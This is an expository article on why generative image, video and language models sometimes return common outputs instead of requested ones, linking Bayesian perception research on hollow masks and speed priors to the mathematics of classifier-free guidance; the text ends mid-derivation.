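# When Learned Priors Override Instructions in Generative Models, and Whether It Can Be Predicted

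## What it means for a prior to override an instruction

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or video after training on a large collection of examples. Such models sometimes return what was common in that collection instead of what the user asked for. In *DCR*, Kang and Zwicker (2026) asked Mochi, an openly available video model, for "a snowy beach with waves". Although the request was clear, Mochi produced a good video of a sunny beach with waves and no snow.

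This failure is a prior override, in which the model produces its usual output instead of what the instruction called for. The prior is what the model tends to produce before taking the specific instruction into account. The term "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, which researchers have long used to explain when expectation outweighs sensory evidence in human perception. A newer question is whether the same theory can predict, before a model answers, that a request will fail in this way.

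### How a model learns what is usual

Mochi is a diffusion model. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the method as a process that gradually turns data into noise, plus a second process, which the model learns, that runs the other way. In a common version, training takes an image x₀ and blends it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

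The factor ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step number t rises, so almost nothing of the image remains at late steps. The network is trained to predict the noise in this mixture of image and noise by minimizing squared error. The best prediction is equivalent to an average of all the images that could be beneath the noise, each weighted by its probability given the noisy image. When the noise is heavy, that includes nearly any image, so the prediction depends mostly on what is most common in the training set. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step.

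*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) describes the usual way to condition a diffusion model on a prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt, treated as a caption, into numbers that the network uses when it guesses the noise. The average is now over images that could lie beneath the noise and would carry such a caption, so the prompt is more like a clue about the hidden image than a command.

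An autoregressive language model reaches a similar result by a different mechanism. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Training on internet text raises the probability of the token that actually came next, and a prompt is the beginning of a text for the model to continue. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this training affects a model's answers even in tasks with exactly one right answer. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in counting. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when a list held 30 letters and 17% when it held 29, presumably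 because the number 30 appears more often in writing.

Those figures come from a 2023 model. Developers also train language models further to follow instructions, a stage that McCoy and colleagues left out of their analysis. A finished model's prior is the result of all its training, including that stage.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, state the rule for vision. An observer wants to infer the state of the world W from an image I. The prior P(W) is the probability of that state before the image arrives, the likelihood P(I|W) is the probability that such a state would produce such an image, and the posterior is

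P(W|I) = P(I|W) · P(W) / P(I)

For a generator, put the candidate output in place of W and the instruction in place of I. Let R be the requested output, U the usual one and E the instruction. Dividing the rule for U by the rule for R removes the awkward bottom term:

P(U|E) / P(R|E) = P(U) / P(R) × P(E|U) / P(E|R)

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of the usual output after taking the instruction into account. P(U)/P(R) is the prior odds, and its size is the prior strength. The evidence ratio, P(E|R)/P(E|U), is how many times more probable the instruction is under the requested output than under the usual one. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds divided by the evidence ratio. Taking logarithms turns this division into subtraction, so the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds minus the log evidence ratio.

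Suppose, hypothetically, that sun outnumbers snow by 1000 to 1 among pictures of beaches with waves, and that a caption with the word "snowy" is 50 times more probable for a snowy beach than for a sunny one. The odds against snow are then 1000 / 50, or 20 to 1, so snow would appear in one sample out of 21, a little under 5%. The caption would have to be 1000 times more probable for a snowy beach to make the odds even, and 19,000 times more probable for snow to appear in 95% of samples. A system that always returned its most probable output would show snow only if that ratio exceeded 1000.

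A ratio of 50 may seem far too low, since hardly anyone writes "snowy" under a photograph of a sunny beach. With clean captions and perfect learning, the ratio would be enormous and the prior would hardly matter. McCoy and colleagues face the same puzzle in their cipher tasks, where only one output fits the input. They explain that a trained network only approximates P(input|output), so several wrong answers keep some probability and the prior can influence which answer the network gives. For images, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues name three flaws in training data that weaken the link between words and images: rare concepts, captions that leave out part of what the image shows, and concepts that almost always appear together. An override therefore requires both a strong prior and weakly learned evidence, so a forecast that measures only the prior can be wrong.

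The rule describes how a system's behaviour should vary, whatever happens inside it. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that language models actually compute a prior and a likelihood, and the same caution applies to diffusion models. The beach arithmetic also leaves out classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that pushes a diffusion model's output towards the prediction it makes when given the prompt.

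### Other reasons a request can fail

The most obvious rival explanation for a failed instruction is that the model lacks the ability to follow it. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) lists garbled lettering and faulty geometry among the most common errors of every model it tested, while the two leaders, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2, lost points mainly by drawing the wrong number of things. Garbled lettering doesn't look like an override, because it isn't more usual than legible lettering. Counting errors are harder to classify. Drawing eight apples instead of seven looks like miscounting, but drawing a hand with the usual five fingers when the prompt asked for six could well be an override.

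A model that lacks an ability can produce the same output as one that has the ability but isn't prompted in a way that elicits it. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues separated the two cases by training small diffusion models on pictures of two coloured shapes, with 54 possible combinations, and then reducing the number of images or trimming the captions. Where prompts stopped working, the researchers fitted a constant vector to example images and added it either to the encoded prompt or to an inner layer of the frozen network. This steering often produced the combination that the prompt had failed to elicit, which showed that the model had the ability. When there were too few training images, steering failed too, and in those cases the model lacked the ability.

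When a prior fills in a detail that the prompt leaves open, it does not override an instruction, because the output contradicts nothing in the prompt. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,831 sets of three prompts, each set describing one scene. One prompt leaves an attribute such as gender or race open, one names the stereotypical attribute, and one names its opposite. With the attribute open, the image model Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of images and the opposite in 5%. That is a strong default, though the benchmark kept only scenes that leaned toward the stereotype.

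Sometimes the model does not recognise a term. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, gave the image generator Midjourney 130 prompts that it was unlikely to recognise, including misspelt words, invented names and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Ten stock images recurred across unrelated prompts, including a portrait of a woman with a bird for a hat. In the terms above, an unrecognised word has an evidence ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the odds. A stock portrait is easy to tell from an override, because an overridden request for an unusual beach still produces a beach. The two failures are harder to tell apart when the unknown word appears among familiar ones, because, as Simonen and colleagues observe, the known concepts then overshadow it. A request for "a beach covered in lumi" (Finnish for snow) might therefore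 produce an ordinary beach and be mistaken for an override.

Finally, the product around the model may change the request. According to OpenAI's documentation for its image tool, a language model automatically revises the user's prompt, and developers can read the result in the revised_prompt field. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar tool that is on by default for several versions of Imagen, Google's image model. Developers can turn it off, and the service returns the rewritten text only when the original has fewer than 30 words. Rewriting can also introduce errors, and the training method in *Seeing is Believing* (2026) includes a step that identifies which part of a rewritten prompt caused the error in the picture. Filters can block the image entirely. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the open prompts that Dai and colleagues sent it, mostly those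 about race, religion and profession.

### Three checks

A user can test for an override without access to the model's insides, by requesting each element alone, requesting the ordinary twin of the scene, and looking at what the wrong output shows. The causes should leave different patterns:

| Cause | Each element alone | Ordinary twin | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior override | Works | Works, and resembles the failed output | The specific common alternative |
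| Missing ability | One element fails, or only the combination does | Often works | Malformed, or neither alternative |
| Ambiguous request | Works | Works | A fair reading of the words |
| Unrecognised term | The term fails | Works | A stock image, or the scene without the term |
| Rewritten or filtered prompt | Usually works | Usually works | Whatever the revised prompt describes, or no image |

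The elements can be requested separately, by asking first for a beach with waves and then for snow. Dai and colleagues ran a similar check, testing whether both explicit prompts for a scene succeeded from the same random seed, the number that sets a sample's randomness. For sexual orientation, disability, nationality and socioeconomic status, both succeeded in at most 12% of cases. Either the generator could not draw these attributes or the model that judged the images could not detect them, so a low rate of stereotyped pictures for these attributes is not evidence about the prior.

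A prompt's ordinary twin keeps the scene but replaces the unusual part with the usual one. Kang and Zwicker replaced the snowy beach with "a tropical beach", and the video closely resembled the one from the snowy prompt, so the word "snowy" had very little effect.

The most important check is what the wrong output shows. Dai and colleagues grouped scenes by how many of three open-prompt images showed the stereotype. When all three did, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype and 54% of requests for its opposite. Of the images that should have shown the opposite, 31% showed the stereotype, so about two thirds of the failures were overrides. When none of the three did, requests for the opposite succeeded less often, around 38% of the time, but only 2.8% of the images showed the stereotype, and most of the failures showed neither attribute. Counting failures alone would therefore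 suggest that a strong prior helps the model follow requests that contradict it. Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used to choose the scenes, also produced more stereotyped outputs as its own default grew stronger, from 4.1% where the default was absent to 47.6% where it was strongest. Dai and colleagues note that this correlation does not establish that the default causes the failures.

The three checks can miss other causes of failure. Combining two elements may be a separate ability, which a model can lack even if it draws each element well. And if a prompt rewriter deletes "snowy", all three checks will point to an override in the image model. The only ways to tell are to read the revised prompt or run the model with the rewriter off.

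### What a forecast might be about

"Can anyone predict prior override?" covers three questions, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

One question is which kinds of request fail more often. The contrast between 31% and 2.8% answers it, which helps someone designing a test or deciding where a product needs extra care. But it is little help in predicting what will happen with a particular prompt. A forecaster who predicted an override for every image in the group with the strongest default would be wrong 69% of the time.

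A forecast can also be about which individual request will fail. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a woman mover helping with relocation" in every image that Dai and colleagues sampled, although it followed more than half of comparable requests. Such a forecast needs the prior strength and the evidence ratio for that prompt, or proxies for them. It predicts a probability, which Kang and Zwicker define in their work as the chance that a sample contains every element of the prompt at once. No formula gives this number, so they estimate it by generating videos and counting how many meet that standard. A fair test of a forecast therefore needs repeated samples of each request, since a single image can make a reliable prompt look unreliable or the reverse.

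The last question is which single sample will fail. In the beach illustration, a perfect forecast for the request is 20 failures in 21, but it does not identify which sample will have the snow. That depends on the random noise that generation starts from. The question matters most for requests that fail some of the time, and hardly arises for those that fail nearly always or nearly never. With an open model, a user can fix the seed, and with it the starting noise, so the outcome could in principle be predicted from that noise or from the first few steps. GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 run behind their companies' interfaces, so Dai and colleagues could use a seed only to vary the call.

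## Perception experiments in which expectation outweighs the senses

The odds form of Bayes' rule suits a choice between two outputs, such as a sunny beach and a snowy one. Psychologists who study how people judge continuous quantities such as speed, size and distance use a version in which the answer can fall anywhere between what a person expects and what the senses register. This version gives an exact condition for when expectation outweighs evidence.

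### The Bayesian observer

Suppose a person judges how fast an object is moving. The eyes supply a measurement m, which equals the true speed s plus random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and variance σ_s². Experience supplies a prior, also Gaussian, centred on a speed μ with variance σ_p². Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the product is

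−(s − μ)² / 2σ_p² − (m − s)² / 2σ_s²

The most probable speed is where this expression peaks, and setting its slope to zero gives

ŝ = w·m + (1 − w)·μ, with w = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_s²)

The percept ŝ is therefore a weighted average of what the person senses and what they expected. The weight w on the senses is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and sensory variances, so a narrower prior or noisier senses shift the percept towards the expectation.

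For example, an object might move at 8 units while the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 4, counting motion in the opposite direction as negative. If the sensory noise has a standard deviation of 2, the weight on the sensory measurement is 16 / (16 + 4), or 0.8, and the average percept is 6.4. With noise of 4, the weight falls to 0.5 and the percept to 4, and with noise of 8, they fall to 0.2 and 1.6. The prior gets more than half the weight whenever the noise has a larger standard deviation than the prior.

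The rule misjudges a speed of 8 as 4, but it minimizes the average squared error as long as real speeds follow the prior. With noise of 4, a person who relied only on the measurement would have an average squared error of 16, and one who followed the rule would have 8. The rule is more accurate for slow objects, which are common under the prior, and less accurate for fast ones, which are unusual. For a stationary object it cuts the error from 16 to 4, while for an object moving at 8 it raises the error from 16 to 20.

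### Hollow masks

When people look at the inside of a mask, they typically see an ordinary face bulging towards them. Grosjean, Rinkenauer and Jainta (2012), in *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?*, note that the illusion persists even when viewers know the mask's true shape and when binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' views, indicates that it is hollow.

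Moving closer strengthens the evidence and eventually ends the illusion. Koessler and Hill (2015), in *Pinhole Viewing Strengthens the Hollow-Face Illusion*, asked 20 students to walk towards a white plastic mask from about 3 metres away, or to back away from it, until its appearance changed between bulging and hollow. The shorter this "flipping distance", the stronger the illusion. On some trials the students used only one eye, which removes disparity. On some they wore glasses with 1.1 mm pinholes, which keep nearly everything in focus and so remove blur as a clue to depth. Both changes shortened the flipping distance, although using one eye made no significant difference when the students were already wearing the pinhole glasses.

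In a follow-up with 12 people, the average flipping distance was 1.52 metres without glasses and 1.07 metres with pinholes. With tinted glasses that dimmed the view about as much as the pinholes did, it was 1.36 metres, which was not significantly different from no glasses, so dimmer light does not explain the pinhole effect. The average was 1.17 metres when viewing with one eye and 1.47 metres with both.

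Only the evidence changed between these comparisons, while the mask and the viewer's experience of faces stayed the same. The prior odds in favour of a bulging face are fixed, and the flipping distance is roughly where the evidence ratio in favour of a hollow one matches them. When a source of evidence is removed, the viewer has to come closer to reach that point.

Sensory evidence that fails to change what people see can still affect their behaviour. Grosjean and colleagues showed virtual masks to 23 adults at a distance of 60 cm, and 12 of them reported both the normal and the hollow mask as pointing towards them on most trials. The nine of these 12 with usable eye recordings saw the hollow mask's nose as pointing towards them 94% of the time, against 95% for the normal mask. Their eyes turned inwards, as they would for a nearby nose, but the movement began later and was only about half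 as large as for the normal mask. Disparity therefore had some influence on their eye movements despite having almost none on their reports.

Only about half of these viewers had the illusion, which suggests that similar experience of faces does not produce the same balance between expectation and the senses in everyone. *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* (Notredame, Pins and colleagues, 2014) lists several studies in which people with schizophrenia were less prone to such depth-inversion illusions, and two in which sleep-deprived volunteers were also less prone to them. Losing a night's sleep hardly changes how many faces a person has seen, so the illusion must depend on more than the frequency of past experience.

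It is also unclear which expectation causes the illusion. The psychologist Richard Gregory attributed it to a lifetime of seeing faces, and people do see an upright hollow face as bulging more often than an upside-down one. But Rogers and Hughes (2023), in *The turn of the dice*, point out that hollow moulds of most other objects look convex too, which suggests a general bias towards convex shapes. Their example is an artwork by Hughes, a pair of hollow dice whose edges and spots give clear binocular evidence of the true shape. Conference visitors walking towards them still saw ordinary, convex dice until they were 100 to 150 cm away with both eyes open, and typically less than 50 cm away with one eye closed. Similarly, a video model that produces an unwanted sunny beach might favour sunshine on beaches specifically or in outdoor scenes generally.

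### Sight and touch

Koessler and Hill did not measure how noisy each clue to depth was, so their results show the direction of the effect but cannot test the weight given to each clue. Ernst and Banks (2002) tested such weights for sight and touch, using a design that researchers have since adapted for AI models. Observers judged the height of a virtual ridge, about 55 mm tall, which they saw through stereo glasses and felt with finger and thumb through force-feedback devices.

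The researchers began by measuring each sense alone. By touch, people could just tell ridges apart when the heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight the threshold was 4% with a clean image, and it rose to 20% as the researchers added visual noise. If the two senses err independently and neither is biased, the least variable way to combine them is to weight each by the reciprocal of its variance. The weight on vision is then

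w_V = σ_T² / (σ_V² + σ_T²)

where σ_V² and σ_T² are the variances of sight and touch. Thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, so the measured ones predict a weight on vision of about 0.82 with the clean image and 0.15 with the noisiest.

Ernst and Banks then made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm and looked for the ordinary ridge that seemed equally tall. The weights they inferred were close to the predicted ones. The visual noise changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each ridge was present. Judgments using both senses also varied less than judgments using either alone, as the formula predicts.

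This is the speed formula with a second sense replacing the prior. Mathematically, a prior is another source of information, whose reading stays the same whatever the object does. However, Ernst and Banks assumed a flat prior, so their experiment supports the weighting rule but not any particular claim about expectations. They also kept the conflict between the senses small, at 11% or less. They suggest that people might discount one sense altogether if the conflict were larger, and a request for snow on a beach conflicts with the usual picture of a beach far more than the senses did in their experiment.

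### The slow-speed prior

Experimenters cannot isolate a prior by removing all sensory evidence, as they can isolate touch by removing sight. The best-studied attempt to get around this problem concerns the perception of speed. A low-contrast pattern, whose light and dark parts differ little, usually appears to move more slowly than a high-contrast pattern at the same speed. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (Seriès and Seitz, 2013) traces the Bayesian explanation to a 2002 model by Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, in which a Gaussian prior centred on zero speed represents the assumption that most objects are still or slow. Low contrast makes the sensory measurement noisier, so it gets less weight and the perceived speed moves towards zero. The model also accounted for a range of other motion illusions.

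Low contrast reliably makes patterns look slower at slow speeds, but results at fast speeds are less consistent, and some earlier experiments found that it made patterns look faster. Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, had six people compare the speeds of drifting stripes over five days, at contrasts of 3%, 15% and 95%. Lower contrast made the stripes look slower in almost every condition. This effect shrank as speed increased when the contrasts were 3% and 15%, but grew when they were 15% and 95%. A Bayesian model with one prior fitted the data reasonably well overall but could not reproduce this reversal, because the same prior applied at every contrast. The fit improved when the researchers added a model of how neurons in the visual cortex respond to speed.

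### Separating the prior from the noise

To find out what prior a person has, researchers work backwards from the person's judgments. The size of the bias is not enough. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, showed that, over a narrow range of speeds,

bias ≈ a · σ²

where a is the slope of the logarithm of the prior and σ² is the variance of the sensory noise. Suppose one person has a slope of −0.5 and a noise variance of 4, and another has a slope of −0.125 and a variance of 16. Both will see the object as 2 units too slow. From the bias alone, nobody could tell a strong prior with good evidence from a weak prior with poor evidence.

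The scatter of the judgments distinguishes the two people, because the judgments have a variance of roughly σ². In this example, the standard deviation of the estimates would be 2 for the person with the strong prior and 4 for the person with the weak prior.

Stocker and Simoncelli had five people choose which of two patterns was moving faster, rather than estimate speeds directly. They tested 72 combinations of speed and contrast, with 80 trials each. For each combination, the researchers plotted how often a person chose one pattern as its speed increased. They estimated the bias from the speed at which the choices split evenly, and the noise from the steepness of the curve. A Bayesian model with 18 parameters per person fitted almost as well as separate curves for every combination, which needed 144.

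The resulting priors peaked at the slowest speeds, as Weiss and colleagues had assumed, but they fell off more gently than a Gaussian, roughly as a power of speed. The difference matters most for extreme values. The logarithm of a Gaussian gets steeper farther from the centre, while the logarithm of a power law gets flatter, so at the same noise level the estimate of a very unusual speed shifts less than the worked example implies.

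This method assumes that the measurement is correct on average and that low contrast only makes it noisier. If low contrast lowered the measurement itself, the fit would wrongly attribute the change to the prior. *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?* tests this possibility by measuring how well people can tell speeds apart at different contrasts.

### Are priors fitted after the fact?

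Stocker and Simoncelli acknowledge that their model could also have fitted the opposite result. If low contrast had made fast patterns look faster, a prior that rises at high speeds would have explained it. Bowers and Davis raised this flexibility as a general objection to Bayesian models in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). They argue that researchers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the penalty for errors until almost any behaviour looks optimal, and that if the data had been different, another Bayesian model would have supported the same conclusion. They also complain that researchers rarely compare these models with simpler, non-Bayesian models.

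Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the objection confuses a framework with the models that researchers build in it. No experiment can refute the Bayesian framework, just as none can refute the germ theory of disease, but a model with a stated prior makes predictions that can fail. They added that other kinds of model have as much freedom, but that this freedom is less visible because researchers don't have to state a prior. Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that, in practice, researchers do treat a successful Bayesian model as evidence that people are close to optimal.

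The objection is strongest when researchers use the same judgments to estimate the prior and to test it, as in the speed experiments. It is much weaker against Ernst and Banks, who derived their predictions from separate measurements of each sense. It is also weaker against a finding described by Seriès and Seitz, that people judging the orientation of blurry or uncertain patterns lean towards horizontal and vertical. The prior that researchers recovered from these judgments matched the orientations they measured in a collection of photographs. Anyone forecasting prior override likewise needs to estimate the prior's strength from something other than the failures being forecast.

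### A speed illusion without a slow-speed prior

A bias might not come from a prior, even when the prior matches the environment. Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, trained a small neural network called MotionNet to identify the speed and direction of motion in 64,000 short clips, made by sliding patches of photographs across a frame. All eight speeds were equally common, so the network could not have learned that slow motion is more frequent. Its speed estimates still fell when contrast fell, as people's do.

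The network's bias towards slow speeds came from the photographs used in its training clips. Neighbouring points in a natural image tend to have similar brightness, so a slow-moving image changes little from frame to frame, and a slow clip has less contrast overall than a fast one. The network had learned to associate low contrast with slow motion. When Rideaux and Welchman reversed that relationship in the clips and trained new networks, those networks estimated higher speeds for low-contrast patterns. Changing how common each speed was did not remove the bias, which persisted in all the networks trained on twice as many slow clips as fast ones, or the reverse.

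The researchers then tested eight people with a pattern whose speed fluctuated, which makes its average speed harder to judge without lowering its contrast. A slow-speed prior should make this pattern look slower too. The pattern did not look significantly slower, even though people's judgments of it varied more than their judgments of a low-contrast pattern, which did look slower. Eight people are too few to rule out a small effect, but the difference between the two conditions was significant.

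Rideaux and Welchman say this does not refute Bayesian accounts, because knowledge of how contrast relates to speed is still a learned expectation. In their view, earlier models attributed that expectation to the wrong source. For a generator, the finding means that counting outcomes in the training data may not be enough to predict what it will favour. Even if a training set held as many snowy beaches as sunny ones, the word "waves" in a prompt could bias the output towards sun if it appeared mostly in captions of sunny beaches.

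### From percepts to generated images

As in perception, overrides in generative models should become more common as the evidence gets weaker or the prior gets stronger. Koessler and Hill weakened the evidence without changing the prior, and a researcher can test a generator in a similar way by stating the unusual detail more or less clearly.

Relying on the prior can be optimal in perception, but this does not carry over to following instructions. A percept is an estimate of a fact, and when the evidence is poor, what usually happens is a good guide to that fact. An instruction sets the target itself, so if a user asks for a speed of 8 and gets 4, the output is wrong by 4, however rare fast objects are. Relying on the prior does better on average, but that average includes all the ordinary requests, so it doesn't help a user who made an unusual one.

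Griffiths and colleagues point out that behaviour is optimal only relative to a specified problem. A diffusion model is trained to guess the noise in captioned pictures, and favouring common images is right for that problem. The user has set a different problem, but relying on the prior is still reasonable when the wording itself is in doubt. If someone types "a sony beach", the model has to infer what they meant, and "sunny" is a better guess than "stony" if sunny beaches are the more common request.

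Instructions also affect people differently from generators. Seriès and Seitz distinguish lifelong "structural" expectations from "contextual" ones. An instruction can create a contextual expectation within moments, and that expectation can override a structural one. Telling a person what to expect therefore changes the prior, whereas in the odds formula for a generator, the prompt is evidence, so experiments that give people instructions don't directly test how a generator handles a prompt.

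The Gaussian observer compromises between prior and evidence, but there is little between a sunny beach and a snowy one except perhaps a beach with patchy snow, so the hollow mask is the closer parallel. Even there, a viewer has one percept at a time, while a generator can produce sun in some samples and snow in others. Noise in the eye also varies from one look to the next, whereas a prompt arrives intact every time. The uncertainty is in how well training linked the prompt's words to images. Scatter among the samples does not measure that uncertainty directly, because a generator varies its output even when the prompt is clear. Stocker and Simoncelli's way of telling a strong prior from weak evidence therefore has no ready equivalent for a generator.

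## What guidance strength can and cannot do

Users of a diffusion model can often raise the guidance scale, which sets how hard classifier-free guidance pushes the output towards the prompt. If a prompt for a snowy beach produces a sunny one because "snowy" carries too little weight, a higher scale should help. Whether it does depends on how well the model learned the word and on what the model would generate with no prompt.

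### Two predictions from one network

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, trace classifier-free guidance to a 2022 paper by Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans. Earlier samplers needed a separate classifier to push noisy images towards the request, whereas classifier-free guidance gets the same push from the diffusion model itself. The only change needed in training is to drop the prompt from randomly chosen examples, as Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation*. The network then learns to predict the noise in an image both with and without a prompt.

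At every step of generation, the sampler asks the network for both guesses and combines them:

ε̃ = ε(x_t, ∅) + w · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

Here x_t is the noisy image, c is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and w is the guidance scale. Suppose that for one pixel the network predicts noise of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At a scale of 1, the sampler uses the prompted prediction, 0.5. At a scale of 3, it uses 0.2 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.1, well above both predictions.

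In some papers, guidance strength includes only the extra push, so their 0 and 6 correspond to 1 and 7 here. All figures below use w as in the formula, where 1 means no extra push.

The guidance scale w multiplies the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. If the network makes the same prediction for "a snowy beach with waves" as for "a beach with waves", raising w amplifies the beach and the waves but not the snow.

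### The tilted density

Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Angle Domain Guidance*, show where the formula comes from. Suppose the aim is to draw images from the density

q(x) ∝ p(x) · p(c|x)^w

where p(x) describes the images the model makes without a prompt, and p(c|x) is the probability that image x would carry the caption c. This is the tilted density. It takes the model's ordinary range of images and reweights it towards those that fit the prompt. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) equals p(x|c) · p(c) / p(x), and p(c) is the same for every image, so

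q(x) ∝ p(x)^(1−w) · p(x|c)^w

Taking logarithms and then the slope with respect to x gives

∇ log q(x) = (1 − w) · ∇ log p(x) + w · ∇ log p(x|c)

These slopes, which researchers call scores, point towards more probable images. A noise prediction is a score multiplied by a negative number that depends only on the noise level, so the weights 1 − w and w also apply to the two noise predictions. Rearranging the weighted sum gives the guidance formula.

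At a scale of 1, the tilted density is ordinary Bayes' rule. At a scale of 2 the evidence counts twice, as if two people had captioned the hidden image independently and written the same words. The prior still counts once. In the odds form,

posterior odds = prior odds / (evidence ratio)^w

### A tipping point for the snowy beach

In the earlier illustration, prior odds of 1000 to 1 and an evidence ratio of 50 left the odds at 20 to 1 against snow. At a scale of 2 they become 1000 / 2500, and 71% of the images show snow. The request draws level where 50^w equals 1000, which is at

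w = ln 1000 / ln 50 ≈ 1.77

and it reaches 95% at about 2.52. These are low settings. The default for Stable Diffusion 3, which Lee and colleagues kept in their experiments on rare concepts, is 7. At that scale an evidence ratio of only 2.7 would be enough to overcome prior odds of 1000 to 1.

The tipping point rises quickly as the evidence weakens. It is about 10 at a ratio of 2 and over 70 at a ratio of 1.1. If the model has learned no link between the word and the image, the ratio is 1 and the odds against snow stay at 1000 to 1 at any scale. The ratio can also fall below 1, because it depends on the whole caption. For example, "snowy" might make the caption three times more probable for a snowy beach, while "waves", which is linked to sunny beaches, makes it five times less probable. If the words act as independent clues, the combined ratio is 0.6. The odds against snow are then about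 1700 to 1 at a scale of 1 and 36,000 to 1 at a scale of 7.

The calculation also suggests how to tell a strong prior from weak evidence in a generator, as Stocker and Simoncelli did for people. The method works only if samplers draw from the tilted density, which they generally don't. Suppose two models both draw snow once in 21 attempts at a scale of 1. One has prior odds of 1000 against snow and an evidence ratio of 50, and the other has prior odds of 20 and an evidence ratio of 1. At a scale of 2, the first model would draw snow 71% of the time, while the second would still draw it once in 21 attempts. The log-odds against snow would fall along a straight line as the scale rises. The line's slope would give the evidence ratio, and its value at a scale of 0 would give the prior strength.

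### Why samplers miss the tilted density

At each noise level, the sampler can combine only its predictions for noisy images. Tilting the noisy densities differs from tilting the clean densities and then adding noise.

A small example shows how guided sampling can miss the tilted distribution. Suppose each image is a single number, normally distributed around 0 with a variance of 1 with the prompt and 4 without it. At a guidance scale of 2, tilting doubles the reciprocal of the first variance and subtracts the reciprocal of the second. This gives 2/1 − 1/4 = 1.75, which is a variance of 0.57. Adding noise with a variance of 3 would raise that to 3.57. But the sampler tilts the distributions after the noise has been added, when their variances are 4 and 7, which gives 2/4 − 1/7 and so a variance of 2.8. The sampler therefore targets too narrow a distribution at this noise level, and the discrepancy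 builds up over the sampling process. A sampler that adds no fresh noise and follows the guided predictions to the end produces a variance of 0.25, less than half the tilted distribution's 0.57.

Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, found the same tendency with two equally common classes of points in a plane. As they raised the guidance scale, the two classes of guided samples became more separated and more tightly clustered than samples from the tilted density would be. At a scale of 5, the clusters were too narrow, and some samples landed where the original data had hardly any points.

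There is an exact expression for the discrepancy. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, proved that a deterministic guided sampler draws from the tilted density multiplied by

exp(−½ · w(w − 1) · D(x))

where D(x) adds up the squared difference between the prompted and unprompted scores along the path that leads to image x, with weights set by the noise schedule. Images whose paths run through regions of strong disagreement become less frequent. The multiplier w(w − 1) is 0 at a scale of 1, 2 at a scale of 2 and 42 at a scale of 7, so the correction can become large at ordinary settings. In a toy problem with known scores, the samples closely matched the formula.

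The proof covers almost any pair of distributions, but applying it to a particular request requires following the paths and adding up the differences. For the beach, D(x) could be larger for the snowy images or for the sunny ones, so the real tipping point could be above or below 1.77.

The tilted density is still useful as a limit. In *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) measured alignment by the average of log p(c|x), and divergence by how far the output distribution moves from the plain prompted one. They proved that, at any given noise level, no distribution with the same divergence has higher alignment than the tilted density. They also showed that, at scale w, a small gain in alignment adds w − 1 times as much divergence. This ratio rises steadily with the scale, from 1 at a scale of 2 to 6 at a scale of 7. When they asked an image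 model for zebras, the actual sampler fell short of the limit at every scale they tested.

### When the unprompted prediction knows too little

The beach calculation also assumes that the unprompted prediction is good. Each extra unit of guidance multiplies the odds against snow by the prompted odds divided by the unprompted odds, which in this example is 20/1000, or 1/50. Guidance makes snow more likely here because the unprompted model favours sun even more strongly than the prompted one does. If the unprompted prediction were too crude to favour either sun or snow, its odds would be 1 to 1, and each extra unit of guidance would multiply the odds against snow by 20.

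Pfrommer and colleagues argue that real unprompted predictions are crude, since images generated without a prompt are of much lower quality than prompted ones. Their model therefore reverses the usual textbook picture of guidance, in which the unprompted distribution is a rich mixture of clusters and the prompt picks out one of them. In their model, the prompted distribution is a mixture of several bell-shaped clusters, all equally far from a common centre, and the unprompted distribution is a single bell curve at that centre with the same spread as each cluster.

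With these assumptions they could solve the guided sampler exactly, and they found two effects. Guidance moves each cluster's centre from μ_k to μ̄ + w(μ_k − μ̄), where μ̄ is the common centre, so whatever distinguishes a cluster gets w times larger. Variances also grow by a factor of w. The sampler then reweights this magnified picture by a factor proportional to

exp(−(w − 1)/(2w) · ‖z‖²)

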